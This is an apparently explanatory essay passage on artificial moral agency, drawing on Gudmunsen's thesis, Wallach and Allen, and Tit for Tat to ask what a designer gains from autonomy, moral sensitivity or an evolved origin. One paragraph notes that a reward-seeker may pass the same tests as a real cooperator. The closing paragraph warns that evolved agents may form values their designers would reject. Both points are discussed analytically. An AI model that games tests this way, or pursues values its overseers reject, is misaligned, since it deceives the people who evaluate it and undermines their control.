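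Gudmunsen (2023), in the University of Leeds doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a moral agent must have intentional states, such as beliefs and aims, respond adequately to moral reasons, and be autonomous enough to be responsible for what it does. A designer would have to add whichever of these a machine lacks. Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent need not be conscious, because people competently judge whether non-humans are moral agents without knowing whether they are conscious.

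Gudmunsen thinks that artificial systems usually fall short of moral agency because they do not both respond to moral reasons and act autonomously. A machine might give good moral answers by deferring to someone else's judgment, for example, but it would not then be responsible for them. Designed agents generally lack autonomy too, though Gudmunsen allows that some kinds of design might avoid this. The thesis therefore recommends evolving agents, along the lines of artificial life research, as the most promising route. Gudmunsen expects evolved agents to be autonomous and to respond to some moral reasons, even if they fall short of moral agency.

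This view distinguishes between two copies of Tit for Tat that make identical moves if a person wrote one and a genetic algorithm evolved the other. The evolved copy has a better claim to autonomy, but it is doubtful that it has enough, because a researcher still chose the payoffs and the opponents. Neither copy responds to moral reasons. Alice has a reason to treat Bob's defection differently if it was an accident or a fair response to her own, but Tit for Tat cannot take that reason into account.

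Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* describes degrees of machine morality along two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to morally relevant facts. At the lowest level, "operational morality", designers and users have settled all the moral questions in advance. Functional morality comes next, and full moral agency is well beyond it. Tit for Tat chooses its moves without supervision, but it does not assess harms or duties, so it has operational morality at most. More rounds of the same game would not make it more sensitive, because the game gives it no other morally relevant facts to respond to.

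### Which disagreements matter to a designer

A disagreement matters for an agent's conduct if the two sides would want it to act differently in some situation. The table applies this test to what critics say Tit for Tat lacks.

| Possible addition | Situation in which the agent would act differently |
|---|---|
| **A record of who is in good standing** | Its partner retaliates for the agent's own mistake |
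| **Concern for outsiders** | Two partners can gain by harming a third party |
| **A standard for judging norms** | An established custom harms everyone who follows it |
| **Feelings, with the same dispositions as before** | None |
| **An evolved origin, with the same code as before** | None |

The first three additions require a different program. For example, to refuse the price-fixing agreement, a shop's program would need information about customers and a reason to weigh their losses. Breeding the program for more generations to increase the shops' profits would not supply either.

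If two programs behave identically in every possible situation, a dispute over which of them "really" punishes is mostly about the meaning of the word, at least for a designer who cares only about conduct. But nobody can test every situation, and a reward-seeker may pass the same tests as a real cooperator. Designers therefore have a practical reason to ask what produces an agent's moves, even if they don't care whether it deserves to be called moral.

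An evolved origin also matters because it may give an agent values of its own. Gudmunsen wants artificial moral agents partly because such values could expose biases that all humans share. A designer who wants dependable conduct would rather avoid agents that form their own values, because they may form ones the designer would reject. The two aims require different machines, so agreeing on a definition of morality would not resolve the conflict.
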